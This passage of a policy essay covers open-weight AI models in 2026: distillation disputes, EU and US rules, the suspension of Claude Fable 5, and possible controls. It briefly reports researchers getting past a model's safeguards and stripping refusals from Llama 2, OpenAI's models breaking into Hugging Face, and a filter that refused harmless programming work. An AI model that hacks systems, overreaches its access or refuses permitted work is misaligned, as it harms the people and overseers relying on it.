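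| 22 July | the White House | Moonshot | large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, and use of restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported Anthropic's February accusation. Some people enjoyed the irony, since AI companies had trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) included the joke "How the turn tables" in its headline.

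Anthropic made the accusation against Alibaba in a letter to senators and White House officials. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Over those 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges average about 26 a day for each account. A busy programmer could easily make that many, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to detect.

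Anthropic also said that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. This is more plausible for programming than for hacking, because Claude's filters make hacking abilities harder to distill.

The public evidence against Moonshot was weaker. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, presented no evidence that K3 had learned from Fable 5's outputs. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since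 Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July.

Xian's reply is good but incomplete. Anthropic first put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June, then suspended it for a time, so the two launches were about five weeks apart. A developer can also add another model's answers near the end of training without starting again. The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5, but they do not rule out some late use of its answers or earlier use of other Claude models.

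People also disagree about whether distillation is theft. Jacob Helberg, an American under-secretary of state, called Moonshot's alleged conduct "a heist". Several AI experts answered that copyright does not protect a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The signatories of the July 2026 letter, which Nvidia hosts, defended the technique itself. They have a point, since companies routinely distil their own models, but this does not excuse a company that opens thousands of fake accounts to get round a supplier's terms.

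The best evidence that distillation matters came after American companies got better at preventing it. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because of stronger safeguards against distillation, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times. If this single anonymous source is right, at least one leading open developer relied on closed models to keep up, and closed developers can slow the spread of power by stopping others from training on their models' answers, as well as by withholding the weights.

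### Who profits from openness

Bostrom described a commercial motive for openness that fits many of the companies in this dispute. A company can profit from giving an idea away if it owns something the idea makes more valuable. His example was a mining company that shares a new extraction method and gains because it owns ore that nobody could reach before.

Chip makers are in a similar position, since every open model needs chips, and limits on Chinese developers take customers away from Nvidia. Stan (2026) writes in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. The American government apparently left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety reviews, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's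 AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

Cloud companies earn money from hosting models, whether or not they made them. Microsoft published the July letter on its site, but it also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it gains from both open and closed models. Start-up investors such as a16z want the companies they back to have cheap models to build on.

A free release brings attention to little-known developers, though Moonshot's recent delays suggest that this motive weakens as a developer gains paying customers. Developers that train their models on the outputs of closed models, a practice called distillation, also depend on it remaining legal and practical.

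Closed developers have the opposite interest. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well such a company can defend its lead. Investors should pay less for Anthropic's shares if a competitor can copy much of Claude's ability by opening enough accounts. The company therefore gains from a crackdown on distillation even if its security concerns are sincere.

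OpenAI has interests on both sides, since it publishes some open models but works to stop others from distilling its closed ones. It gave up little by signing the letter in favour of open weights, because the letter contained no request for any company to publish its best model.

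## What governments require, and whether limits could work

The European Union, the United States and China all allow companies to publish model weights. The EU imposes duties on developers of the largest models, while American governments have relied mostly on advice, voluntary testing and transparency laws. The US federal government's most drastic action against any model in 2026 was against a closed one.

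### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates both European and foreign companies that make general-purpose models available in the EU, including by download. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

*Article 53* of the Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the developer may not charge for the model. Meta's Llama licence would probably not qualify, because it required very large companies to ask for permission. The copyright and data duties still apply to open-source models, because an open release does not necessarily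 reveal much about the training data, as Recital 104 notes.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the training computation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. With 17 trillion tokens, a model crosses the line at about 100 billion parameters. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and a developer can argue that its large one is harmless. Otherwise the developer must test the model against attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

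Two of these duties don't work well for open-weight models. Protecting the files from theft does little good once anyone can download them, and a developer without usage logs will learn of few incidents.

The Act does not ban publishing a model with systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that has published the weights could remove only its own copies. In a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the legislators stressed the importance of contacting regulators early about planned open-source releases, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release.

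The Act also largely does not cover people who modify models. Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. A person who removes a model's refusals, as Gopal and colleagues did with Llama 2, and republishes the result stays far below that threshold.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning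 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### American advice and state laws

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported to President Biden on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed thresholds and prepare to act if a model crossed one. This advice was sensible for the models of 2024, but monitoring helps only if officials recognise a danger before a developer publishes the weights. The NTIA also left the thresholds for others to set.

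President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, left the decision to release with developers, and promised start-ups and academics better access to computing power. It also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up, among other things, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. A framework for voluntary testing followed in August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said it would cover the strongest products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not open-weight models. The article also notes that open models did not yet match the best American ones. That is a reason to test the strongest models first, but a poor reason to exempt a whole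 class of models, particularly one that nobody can withdraw after release. Z.ai published its open model GLM-5.3 about three weeks later. An essay in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

State law is firmer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers must issue a transparency report by the time they deploy a model. The law counts letting others use, modify or copy a model as deployment, so this includes publishing its weights. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in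 California. In both states, a small company with a powerful model avoids the heaviest duties. Neither law exempts open-weight models or stops developers from publishing them.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the best test so far of what a government can do about a model its developer still controls.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
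| 9 June | Anthropic puts Fable 5 on sale and gives Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | the Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | the government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| 30 June | the government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Officials acted because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws. The officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. They then gave it 90 minutes to do so, according to a source at Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic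 could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about ten that night.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that weaker models found the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, which no order could have withdrawn because it belongs to Moonshot's downloadable K2 family. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but if its tests were right, the order kept very little from attackers.

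The company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to future models and quick warnings of misuse. The Commerce Department cited such commitments when it lifted the controls, and kept the right to reimpose them, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

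Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it within hours and restore it with a repair, which would be impossible with published weights. But customers lost a product they relied on because of a letter that contained no explanation. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig warned that similar orders could affect any company whose foreign employees use internal tools that send requests to a controlled model.

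In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a House bill proposed giving the government a standing power to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This power would work only on models that somebody hosts.

### China's two aims

China's leaders want open models and control over them. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness". Webster points out that Xi turned next to security and controllability, and ended by calling for measures against loss of control. A 2023 Chinese regulation also commits the state to emphasizing development and security equally. China's detailed rules on censorship and monitoring apply mainly to AI services hosted in the country.

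Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by informal pressure. Writing on 17 August, Webster therefore inferred that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Eleven days later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking, and Beijing evidently tolerated that too.

Webster doubts some observers' prediction that the Communist Party will act once open models help dissidents, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China must pass through layers of identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. He thinks officials are more likely to act if open models threaten Chinese computer systems. Chinese companies use much of the same software as everyone else, so hackers could turn a Chinese model against them. The stricter release policies that DeepSeek and MiniMax announced in December may be an early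 sign of such concern, though the companies could have acted on their own judgement.

This gives the Chinese government more influence than the US government over the supply of strong open models. If China stopped its companies from publishing, the best remaining open models would be well behind the frontier. If only the United States banned publication, the strongest open models would still be available to everyone.

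### American proposals against Chinese models

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have blocked unlicensed American access to their technology. By July 2026 officials were considering gentler measures, such as limits on government purchases and security warnings (ChinaTechNews, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). By mid-October the department had not listed any developer of Chinese open models over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

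In November, pressure grew on US companies that use Chinese models, but the government did not ban the models. Officials discussed requiring companies that use them, such as Airbnb in its customer service, to say so on their websites (ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report comparing Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions. The committees recommend building an American alternative, tracking which models companies use, sharing information about threats and punishing illicit distillation.

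The comparison with Huawei is only partly fair, because a company can replace a downloaded model more easily than a telephone network. But the committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. That concern is reasonable, but it supports closer testing of models from any country wherever a fault would be serious. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models on these grounds.

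Businesses continue to resist limits. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, which it says lower costs in many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Controls on publication

The most direct limit would be to require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. American export law has generally not restricted published technology. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of some closed models' weights, but it excluded published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.

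An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and would do little about domestic misuse. Limits also raise a constitutional problem, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should protect free speech whether or not they do.

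A licence requirement could still keep a new and unusually dangerous American model private, but it could not bind a developer in Beijing or recall models that are already public. It would therefore be most useful when the American model is far ahead of every open one, and less useful as open models caught up.

### Chips

Controls on chips do reach foreign developers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department blocked Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, which closed a gap in its rules, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule threatened to slow Moonshot's releases.

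Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls limit China's computing power but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek, because developers can also make progress through more efficient methods. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs. Moonshot's troubles suggest that this goes too far, at least if the aim is to slow China's AI development.

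Chip controls slow every model a developer makes, including harmless ones that hospitals might use. The controls may also encourage open release, because a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, or versions that people have altered to stop them refusing requests. Removing them would stop many casual users, who account for much of the harm from fake sexual images, but not people who can get the files from a site in another country.

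The cost of hardware gives governments a stronger point of control. Webster estimates that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, so most users have to rent it. A government could require cloud companies to verify large customers, keep records and close accounts they find being used for attacks. Companies that run a model for their customers could also filter requests, much as closed developers do. Truth on the Market favours concentrating on these firms, which would leave the weights public.

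This control is weakest when a customer rents bare machines and installs the model privately. The cloud company can see how many chips the customer uses, but to learn what runs on them it would have to inspect confidential data, and a bank or hospital may have chosen an open model to avoid that. State hackers can get around the control by buying their own machines, and criminals have already hijacked other people's machines. The control also weakens as smaller models gain abilities that now need a rack of servers. For a few years at most, it is probably the best available check on ordinary criminals misusing the very largest models.

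### Testing before release

Testing before release matters because a government cannot prevent a mistake afterwards. Amodei wants it to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, and the EU already requires something close to it. For open weights, useful tests would have to include hostile fine-tuning. Somebody would also have to decide in advance which result blocks publication, and no government has published such a limit.

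Foreign developers are again the main gap. The EU can fine a Chinese company for skipping the tests, but it may struggle to collect the fine if the company does little business in Europe. A government could forbid its own companies to host or use an untested model. That would protect those companies from the model's faults, but it wouldn't stop attackers, who would ignore the rule.

### Liability and a safe harbour

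Liability would let developers publish models but make them pay for some of the harm. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after developers and investors argued, among other things, that it would discourage open release. A new EU product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. That exemption would cover a hobbyist's model but might not cover one whose weights a company publishes to attract customers.

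A victim would still have to show which model an attacker used and that the model made a difference, and investigators often cannot tell. A court order also has little effect on a developer abroad, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Liability works better for ordinary harms, such as injuries from a faulty medical product with a known supplier.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes rewarding openness instead. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, laboratories that claim this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American models, and competition between the companies hosting them would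 keep prices low.

The bargain is voluntary, so a laboratory that values secrecy more than cooperation could refuse it. Regulators would have to make sure that talks about security did not become agreements on prices. The bargain would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3, but it could draw legitimate users away from Chinese models without banning anything, if the American models were good enough.
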